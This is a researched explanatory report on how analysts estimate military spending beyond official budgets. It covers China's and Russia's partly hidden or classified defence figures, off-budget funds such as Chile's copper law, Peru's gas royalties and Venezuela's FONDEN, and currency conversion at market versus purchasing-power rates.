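There are reasons to discount this agreement beyond the institutes' shared reliance on Wang's research. The official budget made up 73 per cent of SIPRI's total for 2019 and a similar share of IISS's, so they could disagree only about the rest. Both also use the published police budget. SIPRI uses IISS ship counts, so an IISS error could carry over into SIPRI's estimate, though the counts affect less than 1 per cent of its total. Even Yerger and colleagues, who criticise both institutes, adopted SIPRI's 90 per cent figure without testing it.

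### From four times the official budget to about a third more

Outside estimates of China's military spending used to exceed its declarations by much more. According to CSIS, the US Department of Defense thought in 2002 that actual spending might be as much as four times the official budget. A few years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *You're Right, China Has Cooked the Books* reported an IISS estimate of $62.5 billion, two and a half times the official $25 billion.

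Currency conversion probably explains part of the gap, which the magazine's headline treats as proof of false accounting. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted in the early 2000s that IISS converted China's spending at purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that adjusts for what money buys in each country. Because prices in China were low, this gave a higher dollar figure than the market exchange rate would have. Some of today's highest figures also depend on more than budget items. They include the $471 billion for 2024 in Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham's *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) and the $700 billion that a US senator cited in 2023.

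SIPRI's estimates, which use market exchange rates, declined more gradually relative to the official budget:

| Year | Estimate as a multiple of the official budget |
|---|---|
| 1989–98 (Wang) | 1.7–1.8 |
| 2015 (old method) | 1.47 |
| 2019 (old method) | 1.49 |
| 2019 (revised method) | 1.37 |
| 2025 | 1.36 |

Part of the decline after the 1990s probably reflects real changes in how China pays for its forces. When President Jiang Zemin ordered the PLA to give up its businesses in 1998, the government promised to replace the lost income through the defence budget. Such a transfer raises the official figure and narrows the gap even if the PLA has no more to spend. Tian and Su judged that some costs outside the budget in the 1990s and 2000s had probably moved into it by 2019. CSIS concludes that China's official figures may now be closer to its actual spending than they once were. However,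 the fall from 1.49 to 1.37 for 2019 came entirely from SIPRI's change of method.

Exchange rates can distort even the percentage gap. SIPRI estimated China's 2022 spending at $292 billion. Fravel and colleagues put this 27 per cent above the official budget, which implies a budget of about $230 billion. Su and Liang (2023), in *Ten-year review of China's defence budget*, put it 33 per cent above, which implies about $219 billion. The two budget figures probably differ because the higher one uses an exchange rate from earlier in the year, before the yuan weakened. Calculating the gap in yuan avoids the problem.

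The Pentagon's estimates have also come down. In December 2025 it put China's real spending at 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget. CSIS reports this range without saying which budget year it covers, so the dollar equivalent is uncertain:

- If the range covers 2024, when the official budget was about $232 billion, it runs from $306 billion to $378 billion. SIPRI's estimate for that year was $313.7 billion and IISS's was $325 billion.
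- If it covers 2025, when the official budget was about $246.5 billion, it runs from $325 billion to $402 billion. The institutes' estimates were $335.5 billion and $341 billion.

Both institutes' estimates therefore fall in the lower part of the Pentagon's range, whether it covers 2024 or 2025. IISS's estimate is the higher of the two, and the top of the range exceeds it by about $53 billion if the range covers 2024, or about $61 billion if it covers 2025.

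### Beijing's defence of its figures

China denies hiding military spending. In March 2024 its Defence Ministry called the country's defence expenditure "open, transparent, reasonable and appropriate". Beijing also maintains that the official budget covers research and development, according to Modern Diplomacy. Wang's distinction may explain the disagreement, since the budget could include research at the PLA's institutes but omit weapons research at other agencies.

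The government made a fuller case for its spending in its 2019 defence white paper. *Another Chinese Defence White Paper*, published by the British think tank RUSI, described a visible effort to present the spending as a responsible reaction to conditions at home and abroad. A paper from IRSEM, a French military research institute, called the document's openness "half-hearted transparency". IISS's *China's 2019 Defence White Paper* (2019) urged China to explain its spending in more detail and to use the UN's standardised reporting form instead of the simplified one.

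Liff and Erickson (2013) had taken a milder view in *Demystifying China's Defence Spending*. They considered the details unclear but saw "no mystery" in the overall spending, which supported military modernisation and China's stated territorial aims.

Beijing's better argument is that every country leaves defence-related items out of its official budget, as Fravel and colleagues point out. By their count, such items make up 30 per cent of China's defence spending and 31 to 36 per cent of America's. They criticise analysts who add paramilitary forces and veterans' payments to China's total without making the same additions for the United States.

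SIPRI also adjusts the US figure, but by a smaller percentage than China's. For fiscal 2020 it started with the Defense Department's $690 billion and added $34 billion from the Department of Energy, about $47 billion for intelligence and $6.7 billion in State Department military assistance. The total was 13 per cent above the Defense Department's spending, while SIPRI's estimate for China that year was 35 per cent above the official budget.

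Some of that difference arises because SIPRI's breakdown for China has lines for the coast guard and payments to former soldiers, while its breakdown for the United States has none for the US Coast Guard or the Department of Veterans Affairs. Removing both lines from China's total would reduce its gap for 2020 from 35 to about 22 per cent. The like-for-like figure is probably between the two, because some of the payments to former soldiers are pensions, which SIPRI counts for every country.

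The US and China differ more clearly in how much outsiders can verify. CSIS notes that US budget documents are detailed enough for analysts to find and add the missing items easily. For China, analysts can add spending on the police and former soldiers, but not on research. China could settle much of the dispute over research spending by publishing the science budgets of the 15 agencies that do not disclose them, along with the military share of each.

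## Rebuilding spending when the budget is largely classified: Russia

Russia still publishes a total for its defence budget but classifies most of the lines that make it up, whereas analysts of China have to look for military spending that the official budget leaves out. In 2025 the National Defence chapter of the federal budget, Russia's official defence budget, came to 13.6 trillion roubles, of which outsiders could trace only 2.9 trillion to named items. Analysts can still estimate Russia's total military spending fairly closely, provided the published totals are true.

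The standard method comes from Julian Cooper, an emeritus professor at the University of Birmingham who writes SIPRI's papers on the Russian budget. *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) applied it to 2025–2028.

### What Russia still publishes

The federal budget has 14 chapters, such as National Defence, Social Policy and Healthcare. The budget law lists each chapter's open spending line by line but omits classified spending. Until the draft budget for 2025, the government also released an appendix with the full total for every chapter and subchapter, open and classified together. SIPRI's *Preparing for a Fourth Year of War*, Cooper's paper on that budget, reports that in autumn 2024 the government withheld the appendix and released only chapter totals. Parliament then amended the draft. Only deputies with security clearance saw the changes to classified spending, and the final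 law omitted even the chapter totals.

The Finance Ministry released the chapter totals without publicity on 27 December 2024 in its "Budget for Citizens", a summary cut to 18 pages from more than 60 the year before. The edition for 2026 came out on 29 December 2025 and has 20 pages. Cooper's method depends on these totals. Without them, an analyst could still calculate how much of the whole budget was classified, but would have to guess how much of that was for defence.

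The Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research institute, estimates that classified spending rose from 15.1 per cent of the federal budget in 2021 to 28.6 per cent in 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

### Cooper's sum for 2025

Cooper first subtracts the open lines from the National Defence total, which leaves the classified residual. He then adds military spending from other chapters.

| Item | 2025, billion roubles |
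|---|---|
| National Defence, total | 13,575 |
| of which open lines | 2,884 |
| of which classified residual | 10,691 |
| Military pensions | 557 |
| Social support paid by the Defence Ministry | 604 |
| Classified spending in the Social Policy chapter | 242 |
| National Guard | 393 |
| Border Service | 244 |
| Defence Ministry housing, health, education and similar items | 339 |
| Closed military and nuclear towns, Baikonur space centre | 10 |
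| Total military expenditure | 15,964 |

The residual was 79 per cent of the National Defence chapter, up from an estimated 73 per cent in 2024. It includes most weapons purchases. *An update on Russian military spending*, by Janis Kluge, who studies the Russian economy at the German research institute SWP, puts these purchases at several trillion roubles a year. The residual presumably also includes the nuclear weapons complex, for which the open budget shows no spending.

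A large residual makes it hard to tell what Russia is buying, but it adds little uncertainty to the total. The residual lies inside the defence chapter, so Cooper counts all of it, whereas for China SIPRI had to assume that 90 per cent of a science residual was military. His total may slightly overstate military spending, because the chapter also pays for preparing the civilian economy for mobilisation. SIPRI's definition excludes that cost, but Cooper cannot subtract it because the amount is classified.

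Most of the items from other chapters are open lines in the Defence Ministry's budget. Cooper finds the classified social spending by repeating the subtraction for the Social Policy chapter, and he judges the result to be clearly military. The Border Service figure and the 25.5 billion roubles he adds for the National Guard's equipment orders are estimates. Together, these estimates and the classified social spending make up only about 3 per cent of his total.

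SIPRI's own summary (2026) describes classified social policy as a new category within the National Defence budget, whereas Cooper's table places it in the Social Policy chapter. If SIPRI's description were right, Cooper would be counting 242 billion roubles (1.5 per cent of his total) twice.

Cooper also cites the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, who said in December 2025 that his ministry had spent 7.3 per cent of GDP that year. Cooper's total is 7.5 per cent, or 7.2 per cent without the National Guard and the Border Service. The match supports Cooper's arithmetic, but Belousov's figure is another declaration by the same government. The figures for 2024 differ more. President Putin quoted Belousov a year earlier as giving 6.3 per cent, while Cooper now estimates 7.2 per cent, though Belousov may have meant only the National Defence chapter.

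### Military spending that changes chapters

Declared defence spending can rise or fall because the government moves an item from one budget chapter to another. In October 2024 the budget included 915 billion roubles of social support from the Defence Ministry, such as payments to soldiers and their families. The 2025 budget law had only about 800 billion under Social Policy, including the new classified part. Cooper concludes that the government had almost certainly moved the rest to the classified part of National Defence. A line for soldiers' housing subsidies, worth 350 billion roubles in the 2024 budget law, disappeared from Social Policy and may have been moved there too. Some of the increase in declared defence spending for 2025 was therefore probably money previously listed under another chapter.

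The 2026 budget seems to reverse part of this shift. Between the draft and the final law, National Defence fell by 810 billion roubles and Social Policy rose by 735 billion. Classified social spending more than doubled from 2025, to 594 billion. As a result, planned National Defence spending for 2026 was 11 per cent lower than in 2025, but Cooper's total was only 7 per cent lower.

### Planned and actual spending

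Cooper's totals for 2025 and 2026 are for planned spending, because Russia no longer publishes its actual defence spending. Wartime plans have been poor predictors of what Russia spends. SIPRI's *Russia's Military Expenditure During Its War Against Ukraine* (2023) put budgeted spending for 2023 at 6.6 trillion roubles and found no sign of an unusual surge early that year. Cooper now estimates that Russia spent 9.4 trillion, 42 per cent more. Part of the difference reflects better data, since he has revised his figures using official accounts for 2022.

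Kluge estimates actual spending during the year from the figures Russia still publishes, which are total federal spending and, every quarter, the open budget lines. He subtracts the open lines from the total and assumes that a fixed share of the classified remainder is military. In the first quarter of 2026, total spending was 12.8 trillion roubles, of which 4.9 trillion was classified. Kluge (2026), in *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026*, counts 85 per cent of the classified amount as military, or 4.2 trillion, and adds military spending in the open lines to reach 5.9 trillion. Changing the assumed share by 10 percentage points would change the result by about 8 per cent, so this estimate is much less certain than Cooper's sum.

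Kluge estimates that Russia spent about 16.7 trillion roubles on its military in 2025, or 7.8 per cent of GDP, against a planned 7.1 per cent. Cooper thinks the final figure may have been about 16.2 trillion, because total federal spending exceeded the amended budget by 630 billion.

Russia planned to cut military spending to 14.9 trillion roubles in 2026. *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans* (Kluge 2026) reports that it instead spent 10.7 trillion in the first six months, 30 per cent more than a year earlier and 72 per cent of the amount planned for the whole year. After the first quarter, Kluge had suggested that the rise might be temporary, because the Finance Ministry might have pushed some 2025 spending into the new year to keep the 2025 deficit on target, or paid arms makers earlier than usual. In either case, growth should have slowed in the second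 quarter, but Kluge's rounded figures imply that spending from April to June was about 4.8 trillion roubles, again roughly 30 per cent higher than a year before.

Kluge projects that military spending will exceed 9 per cent of GDP in 2026 if this pace continues. Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026) reported that federal spending that year would reach 48.6 trillion roubles, 4.5 trillion more than the original budget. Even if all the extra money went to the military, Cooper's total would rise only to 19.4 trillion, or about 8.3 per cent of GDP, so reaching 9 per cent would also require cuts to planned civilian spending. The government does not intend to disclose the actual defence figure for 2026. For 2027 it plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defence, up from the 13.5 trillion previously budgeted.

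### Why SIPRI and IISS agree

SIPRI's estimate for 2025 and IISS's NATO-defined figure differ by 2 per cent in dollars. In roubles, Cooper's total is 16.0 trillion and IISS's is 15.6 trillion. NATO's stricter test for paramilitary forces may explain some of the difference, since leaving out the Border Service alone would lower Cooper's total by 0.24 trillion.

As with China, the estimates are close largely because both start from the same published figure, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The official budget of 13.5 trillion roubles makes up 87 per cent of IISS's total, and the National Defence chapter makes up 85 per cent of Cooper's. If Russia had really spent 15.6 trillion under this chapter instead of 13.6 trillion, both estimates would be 2 trillion too low but still only 0.4 trillion apart.

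Other researchers' figures add little confirmation because they rely on the same sources. The Bank of Finland uses Russia's budget plans to calculate estimates similar to SIPRI's (*Russia further increases military expenditure at the expense of other financing needs*, Bank of Finland Bulletin). Kluge (2026) uses Finance Ministry data in *Russian Budget Monitor*, and he based his estimate of the military share of classified spending for 2024 on Cooper's work.

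Two similar estimates of real growth in Russian military spending in 2024 may both be too high. McGerty and Dewey put it at 56.9 per cent. Cooper, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, put it at 53 per cent but warned that the totals for 2022 and 2023 were uncertain. After he revised those totals, his figure for 2024 fell to 38 per cent. If the revision is right, both higher estimates probably compared 2024 with too low a total for 2023.

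### Regional payments and other war costs

Cooper's total excludes some war spending by Russia's regions. In 2025 they allocated about 0.5 trillion roubles to bonuses for new recruits and another 0.5 trillion to compensation for the wounded and the families of the dead. Adding both would raise his total by 6 per cent, to about 17 trillion roubles or 7.9 per cent of GDP. McGerty and Dewey likewise warn that their NATO-defined figure probably understates the cost of the war, partly because of spending in regional budgets.

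The figure for bonuses is plausible. Re: Russia (2025), a Russian analysis website, reported that the Defence Ministry was recruiting 1,300 people a day. At that rate it would recruit about 475,000 people in a year, and 0.5 trillion roubles would cover an average regional bonus of a little over 1 million roubles. In late 2024 the minimum regional bonus was 400,000 roubles, and some regions offered 3 million.

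Cooper excludes other costs that result from the war because they are not military spending. These include the 437 billion roubles that Russia budgeted for Crimea and the other occupied parts of Ukraine in 2025, and the more than 220 billion it gave the border region of Kursk over 2024 and 2025. He also omits a secret defence research programme, which he thinks costs 40–60 billion or more a year, because he has no direct figure for it. But much of Russia's military spending, such as that on nuclear forces, has little to do with Ukraine. Belousov's figures imply that the war itself cost 5.1 per cent of GDP in 2025.

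### Bank loans to arms makers

Craig Kennedy, a former investment banker now at Harvard's Davis Center, argues that Russia also finances the war through its banks. A law of 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began, lets the state force banks to lend to war-related businesses on terms it sets (The Moscow Times, 2025). Corporate borrowing has grown by a record $415 billion since mid-2022. Kennedy attributes $210–250 billion of this, or 21–25 trillion roubles, to compulsory loans to defence contractors (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Hidden War Debt Creates a Looming Credit Crisis*, 2025). In *Russia's Hidden War Debt*, he calls his figure "a broad estimate".

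The newspaper compared these loans with defence spending of just over 10 trillion roubles in 2024, which makes them look larger than they are. The loans built up over about two and a half years, and the 10 trillion appears to cover only the National Defence chapter. Cooper's totals for the same period come to roughly 27 trillion roubles, and Kennedy's figure would still equal more than three-quarters of that.

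Adding arms factories' loans to military spending would count many weapons twice. If a factory borrows 1 billion roubles to build tanks, delivers them, and repays the bank with the 1 billion it receives from the Defence Ministry, the budget already records the full cost. But if the ministry pays only 700 million and the state later has to cover the bank's loss, the defence budget omits 300 million of the cost.

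*The Russian Economy* (2025), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, therefore treats the loans as contingent liabilities, which the state pays only if borrowers fail to repay. SITE (2025), an economics institute in Stockholm, accepts Kennedy's analysis and describes the loans as implicitly guaranteed. If a tenth of them were not repaid and the state covered the loss, it would cost the state 2.1–2.5 trillion roubles, or 13–16 per cent of Cooper's total for 2025.

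Some economists think Russia's economy is much stronger than warnings of a wave of bankruptcies suggest. Cooper thought Western reports of serious economic trouble in late 2024 were overstated. These objections concern the risk of a crisis, and the loans could be as large as Kennedy estimates without causing one. But they matter for estimates of military spending, because the state will bear less of the cost if most borrowers repay.

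### Germany's higher estimate

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, published a much higher estimate in February 2026. It put Russia's military spending in 2025 at almost half the state budget and about 10 per cent of GDP, according to European Pravda's *German intelligence* (2026). UNN's *Russia is spending significantly more money on military needs than previously thought* gives the agency's figures for earlier years, which also exceed Cooper's:

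| Year | Cooper, trillion roubles | Cooper, % of GDP | BND, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 16.0 | 7.5 | about 10 |

The BND also said that spending in recent years had been up to 66 per cent above the official figures, according to Defence24, a Polish defence news site. The excess for 2025 seems slightly smaller. Ten per cent of GDP is about 21.4 trillion roubles, which is 57 per cent above the National Defence chapter and 34 per cent above Cooper's total.

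The BND says it analysed Russian budget data and found that Russia defines defence spending more narrowly than NATO does. This helps explain why its estimate exceeds the official figure, but not why it exceeds Cooper's total by 5.4 trillion roubles, because Cooper already includes much of what the official figure omits, such as military housing and payments to soldiers' families. Adding the regions' 1 trillion and the 0.4 trillion for occupied territory to Cooper's total would still leave about 4 trillion unexplained. The BND may have secret sources for the rest, but outsiders cannot check them as they can check Cooper's sum.

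Another possibility is that Russia's published totals are false. The BND later put the federal deficit for 2025 at just over 8 trillion roubles, according to Defence24, while the amended budget showed 5.7 trillion. If the difference were all unreported military spending, it would account for more than half of the unexplained 4 trillion, and the estimates by Cooper, SIPRI and IISS would all be too low. But Russia could also have understated its deficit by overstating revenue.

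## Finding military money outside the state budget

Most of the money that analysts add to the Chinese and Russian defence budgets appears elsewhere in the state budget. Some armed forces also have income that never passes through the state budget, such as a levy on a mining company's sales or the profits of their own businesses. Outsiders can measure this income only if another institution keeps a record of it and the record becomes public. Including it can raise spending estimates substantially. *Transparency in military expenditure*, a SIPRI yearbook chapter by Tian, Lopes da Silva and Wezeman, reports that a Venezuelan state fund added an average of 26 per cent to the country's military spending in 2005–15.

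Nobody has a reliable count of the states that finance their forces outside the state budget. In *Off-budget military expenditure and revenue*, a paper on Cambodia, Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Uganda, Hendrickson and Ball (2002) thought the practice was more widespread than generally recognised. Their list of sources includes military businesses, natural resources, special funds, barter and war levies. These sources leave very different traces, and some leave hardly any.

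### Chile's copper law

From 1958 to 2019 a Chilean law reserved 10 per cent of the state's copper export revenue for buying and maintaining weapons. Codelco, the state copper company, paid the money in dollars into three secret accounts at the central bank, one each for the army, navy and air force, according to Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer*. The law also guaranteed a minimum of $90 million a year at first and later $180 million. The levy applied to export sales rather than profits, so sales of $10 billion would have cost Codelco $1 billion even in a loss-making year.

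The full text of the law was secret until December 2016, when the official gazette printed it (Diario Oficial, 2016). Under the law, even the state auditor had to check the money confidentially. But Codelco's annual report gave the amounts it transferred, so SIPRI could add them to Chile's spending. In 2017 these transfers were still the only off-budget flow in South America that SIPRI's data included, according to SIPRI's *Improving South American military expenditure data*.

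The secrecy mattered more for how the money was spent. By one estimate, about $11 million was lost through irregular arms purchases in 2010–14. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development called the law "highly inappropriate from a budgetary point of view". In September 2019 Chile partially replaced it with two funds, one for long-term investment and one for contingencies, and Congress must now approve what they spend on arms. SIPRI regards this as the official end of off-budget military funding in Chile.

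### Peru: from gas royalties to a corrected total

Peru created a Fund for the Armed Forces and National Police in 2004 and gave it a share of the royalties from two blocks of the Camisea gas project. Five ministers run the fund outside the control of Congress, and the national budget does not include it. Tian and colleagues used two public sources to work out the military's income: the law that fixes the shares and the royalty reports of Perupetro, the state agency that oversees oil and gas contracts.

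For 2011 the sum runs as follows:

- Block 56 paid $700 million in royalties, and the fund received 30 per cent, or $210 million.
- Block 88 paid $574 million, and the fund received 40 per cent, or $230 million.
- The fund's income was therefore $440 million.
- The army, navy, air force and police each receive a quarter. Leaving out the police gives $330 million for the armed forces.

SIPRI's original estimate for that year, which left out the fund, was $2,025 million. Adding $330 million brings it to $2,355 million, an increase of 16 per cent. The table shows the same correction for other years, using the original estimate in place of the official figure.

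| Year | Original estimate, $ million | From the fund, $ million | Revised total, $ million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,149 | 47.5 | 1,197 | 4% |
| 2008 | 1,385 | 118 | 1,504 | 9% |
| 2011 | 2,025 | 330 | 2,355 | 16% |
| 2014 | 2,929 | 288 | 3,218 | 10% |
| 2017 | 1,926 | 160 | 2,086 | 8% |

(The 2005 figure includes $18.8 million from a one-off treasury payment.)

Over the whole period the armed forces received $2.4 billion from the fund. Omitting this money had distorted the trend in spending as well as the level, because the fund's income depended on gas production and prices. Spending rose by 57 per cent between 2008 and 2011 and by 37 per cent between 2011 and 2014 on the revised figures, compared with 46 and 45 per cent on the original ones.

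The calculation shows what the armed forces were due under the law, which may differ from what they spent in a given year. If the ministers had saved $200 million in 2011 to buy aircraft in 2013, the revised figures would be too high for 2011 and too low for 2013. Tian and colleagues could not find out what the money bought, so the total for 2005–17 is safer to use than the figure for any single year.

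### Venezuela: a list for parliament

Military spending from Venezuela's National Development Fund, FONDEN, was harder to measure because no law fixed the military's share. The government created the fund in 2005 to pay for health, education, infrastructure and other development projects. The central bank and the state oil company, PDVSA, provided most of its money, and by 2015 it had put $176 billion into 791 projects. SIPRI knew some of this money paid for weapons, but the government reported only totals for the whole fund, so SIPRI added none of it to Venezuela's military spending figures.

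The National Assembly's accounts committee pressed the planning and finance ministry in 2010 to explain how it was using FONDEN. A few months later the minister, Jorge Giordani, presented a detailed list. FONDEN had committed $4.87 billion to defence projects by the end of 2010, including $2.17 billion for 24 Russian Su-30 fighters. It had also set aside $9.9 million to educate 40 cadets in Belarus, about $250,000 each.

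The list dates from April 2011, but SIPRI says it was disclosed in 2017 and began to use it only then. SIPRI then found the ministries' annual accounts for later years. For 2005–09 it relied on a 2011 article by J. Colgan in the *Journal of Peace Research* that had criticised SIPRI's Venezuelan data for missing these purchases. The amounts in the official list differed from Colgan's, but the list confirmed that the fund had paid for a great many weapons.

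SIPRI first estimated that FONDEN would add an average of 22 per cent to Venezuela's military spending in 2006–16, with yearly increases ranging from 1 to 43 per cent. The later average of 26 per cent covers slightly different years. The amounts are uncertain even with official records, since Tian and colleagues put the military's receipts for 2005–13 at $6.2 billion in one passage and $6.9 billion in another. They also believe the corrected totals are too low, because SIPRI had not yet counted money the armed forces received from two other funds, one of them a joint fund with China.

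### Weapons bought on credit or with oil

Venezuela also bought weapons with loans from Russia, its main supplier. Its published military spending fell by 27.3 per cent in 2010 while arms purchases continued, and MercoPress (2011) warned that their cost might not appear in the budget. The best evidence of purchases made with loans is often abroad, in the lender's accounts or the seller's export reports. If those records are not available, an analyst can estimate the cost by multiplying the number of weapons delivered by a unit price.

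Russian sources suggest that the 24 Su-30s cost about $1.5 billion, but FONDEN set aside 44 per cent more, which Tian and colleagues see as a possible sign of corruption or misuse. Using the Russian price would have underestimated what Venezuela paid, but using the Venezuelan figure may mean counting stolen money as military spending.

Analysts must also decide when to count the cost of equipment bought with loans. Suppose a country borrows $2 billion for ships and repays it over ten years through the finance ministry. The analyst can count $2 billion on delivery or count the repayments as they fall due, but counting both would record the ships twice. The same double counting can happen with Russia's bank loans to arms makers, or if a fund such as FONDEN repays the loan.

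Arms purchases paid for in oil can be even harder to trace than those financed by loans. A government that trades 10 million barrels of oil, valued at $80 each, for missiles spends $800 million without any payment from its defence budget. An outsider would need to know the quantity of oil and the price the two sides agreed to estimate the cost.

Oil revenue often pays for the parts of Iran's missile and drone programmes that its official military budget leaves out. Iran's 2025 budget raised funding by 50 per cent for the country's main maker of military aircraft and drones and by 44 per cent for its ballistic missile producer. SIPRI thinks these allocations are probably only a small part of what Iran spent on weapons. Zubaida Karim, a SIPRI researcher quoted by Dawn, said the official figures "almost certainly understate" Iran's spending, but SIPRI does not say by how much.

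### Businesses that belong to the armed forces

Indonesia's armed forces relied heavily on their own businesses before the country's reforms, and the militaries of Egypt and Myanmar still control large business groups. Ecuador's military has owned oil companies since the 1970s, and much of the profit from these companies supplements the military budget. The military also received a share of Ecuador's oil export revenue from 1972 to 2008.

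Researchers can start with company accounts where they exist, but sales figures greatly exaggerate what a business adds to military spending. If an army's cement company sells $500 million of cement, makes a profit of $50 million and gives $20 million of this to army units, the analyst should add $20 million. If the other $30 million goes to generals' private bank accounts, it is corruption and buys no military goods or services. Without company accounts, researchers fall back on a rule of thumb, as Wang did for China's military businesses.

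Outsiders rarely have enough information to make better estimates of military money outside the state budget. Transparency International's defence programme compiles the Government Defence Integrity Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on their safeguards against corruption. In its latest results, for 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the average score was 20 for transparency in the scrutiny of military-owned businesses and 5 for transparency about the military's involvement in natural resources (Transparency International Defence & Security, *Resilience at Risk*, 2026).

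### Security money spent at an official's discretion

Nigeria's "security votes" are sums that the president, state governors and other officials can spend on security largely as they choose. A budget may show the lump sum, but officials often publish no account of how they spent it. A governor might use it for fuel for army patrols, overtime for police or payments to informers. Only the fuel clearly counts as military expenditure, so an analyst who knows the total still has to guess the military share.

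In Madagascar and Mali, some intelligence agencies receive money through special accounts or from allocations that the executive controls. Kenya and Senegal publish their defence and intelligence budgets as single lines or in very broad categories, which shows the total but hides any secret items within it. Transparency International Defence & Security found that auditors who examine such spending often report only to the executive or the military leadership, as in Burundi and Madagascar.

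Discretionary funds are probably the hardest off-budget source of military money to estimate. Chile's copper levy passed through a company that published its sales, and Peru's gas royalties followed a formula set in law. A discretionary fund may have no published sales figures or legal formula behind it, and the person who spends the money may be the only one who knows where it went.

### Germany and Türkiye: special funds in public view

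Off-budget military spending can be public. In 2022 Germany created a special fund of €100 billion for its armed forces, financed by borrowing and separate from the core defence budget. Parliament voted for it, and the government publishes a spending plan for the fund with each year's budget. An analyst who compared SIPRI's estimate with the core budget alone would find a gap, but could explain much of it from public documents.

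SIPRI describes Germany's off-budget mechanisms as a way around the "debt brake", which limits the budget deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Since a reform in 2025, the limit no longer applies to military spending above 1 per cent of GDP. SIPRI puts Germany's military spending in 2025 at $114 billion, or 2.3 per cent of GDP, so by that measure about $64 billion was above the threshold. Money borrowed under the reform can go through the ordinary budget, where researchers can find it without a special search.

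Türkiye pays for much of its arms industry through a special fund. Payments into it rose by 25 per cent in 2025 and made up 22 per cent of the country's military expenditure, or about $6.6 billion of $30.0 billion. This share was larger than FONDEN's average in Venezuela, but SIPRI was able to identify it without a parliamentary inquiry.

### What the integrity index measures

Most cross-country research covers a single region. In a 2012 SIPRI study of Latin America and the Caribbean, Mark Bromley and Carina Solmirano found that every state they surveyed now published its defence budget, but that Chile, Peru and Venezuela paid for a major share of their weapons directly from copper, gas and oil revenue. An earlier SIPRI book, *Budgeting for the Military Sector in Africa* (2006), examined how African governments plan and control military spending.

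The integrity index has the widest coverage. Its 2020 edition assessed 86 countries and found that nearly two-thirds faced a high to critical risk of corruption in defence, according to Transparency International UK's *62 countries high risk defence and security corruption index reveals* (2021). The 2025 edition will cover about 60 countries. Transparency International Defence & Security is releasing it region by region, starting with the 17 African countries in March 2026.

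On off-budget spending those countries averaged 43 out of 100, which the index classes as a high risk. Some of the scores were:

| Country | Score on off-budget spending |
|---|---|
| Benin | 100 |
| South Africa | 100 |
| Mozambique | 58 |
| Zimbabwe | 33 |
| Niger | 0 |
| South Sudan | 0 |

Benin and South Africa keep defence spending within the formal budget, subject to parliamentary scrutiny. The law in Mozambique and Zimbabwe prohibits spending outside the budget, but money still moves through parallel channels, especially for intelligence and internal security. In Niger and South Sudan, the legal controls have lapsed, been overridden or never fully existed.

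The scores measure rules and practice, so they cannot be converted into an amount of money. Niger's zero is a reason to distrust its declared total, but it does not show whether the true figure is 5 per cent higher or double. A high score does not prove openness either. Benin has the top score for keeping spending on the budget but a zero for disclosing secret spending, as do all the other countries except South Africa, which scored 25. Germany's special fund, by contrast, is outside the core budget but open to inspection.

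### Flows that nobody records

Analysts who search other institutions' records find some kinds of military money more easily than others. Copper, gas and oil revenue probably features so heavily in the research partly because companies and regulators track sales and royalties for their own purposes. Cash that a president hands to a commander may leave no record at all. Corrected totals are therefore usually minimum figures, unless the analyst has counted something twice or included money that the forces never spent for military purposes.

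Differences in what the estimates include can make comparisons between countries misleading. SIPRI's revised figures for Peru include gas money that the country's budget leaves out, but its figure for Iran includes no estimate of the oil money outside the official budget. A reader who compared the two figures directly would underestimate Iran's spending relative to Peru's. A country with better records can also appear to use more off-budget money than a neighbour that keeps no records.

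State auditors are well placed to find military money that other records miss, but many cannot examine it. In 41 per cent of the African countries in the index, the state auditor has a formal mandate to audit defence but does so irregularly and in little depth, often leaving out secret spending and off-budget funds. About 70 per cent of the countries scored zero for auditing secret programmes.

Governments can also stop publishing records. When Tian and colleagues wrote, Venezuela had published no accounts of FONDEN's projects for 2016 or 2017, so a series built from those accounts would show the fund's military spending ending in 2015, whether or not the armed forces received more money from it. Venezuela has since gone several years without publishing any military spending figures. SIPRI's data still include a figure for Niger, $449.9 million for 2025 at 2024 prices, but a 2024 law exempts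 all defence matters from the rules on public procurement and public accounting, according to Transparency International Defence & Security.

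## Converting estimates into dollars

Analysts who agree on what a country spends in its own currency can publish very different dollar totals if they convert at different rates, such as the market exchange rate (MER) and purchasing power parity (PPP). IISS put Russia's 2024 military spending at $146 billion at MER and $462 billion at PPP. The choice of rate also explains much of the dispute over whether China spends nearly as much as the United States.

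### One budget at two rates

Suppose a country spends 100 billion crowns on its armed forces. At a market exchange rate (MER) of 10 crowns to the dollar, that is $10 billion. But food, rent and haircuts are cheaper there, and a basket of goods and services that costs $1 in America costs 5 crowns. At a purchasing power parity (PPP) rate of 5 crowns to the dollar, the same spending is worth $20 billion.

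The better conversion rate depends on what the money buys. Suppose a country spends 40 billion crowns on soldiers' pay and 60 billion on imported missiles, with a market rate of 10 crowns to the dollar and a PPP rate of 5. At $1 million each, it gets 6,000 missiles for $6 billion. The PPP rate would value them at $12 billion, twice what the seller charges. The PPP rate suits pay better, because soldiers shop at local prices and the army competes with local employers for recruits. Converting pay at the PPP rate and missiles at the market rate gives $8 billion plus $6 billion, or $14 billion in all. Economists call the overall rate from this method, here about 7.1 crowns to the dollar, a military PPP.

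Pay is different, according to IISS's 2022 paper on military expenditure, because trade tends to even out wages much less than the prices of goods that cross borders. In 2019 China spent about 490 billion yuan on military personnel, which was $71 billion at market exchange rates and less than half of America's $157 billion. Yet China had 2 million people on active service and the United States had 1.4 million. China therefore spent 245,000 yuan per service member and the United States $112,000, so 2.2 yuan paid for as much manpower in China as a dollar did in America, compared with a market rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

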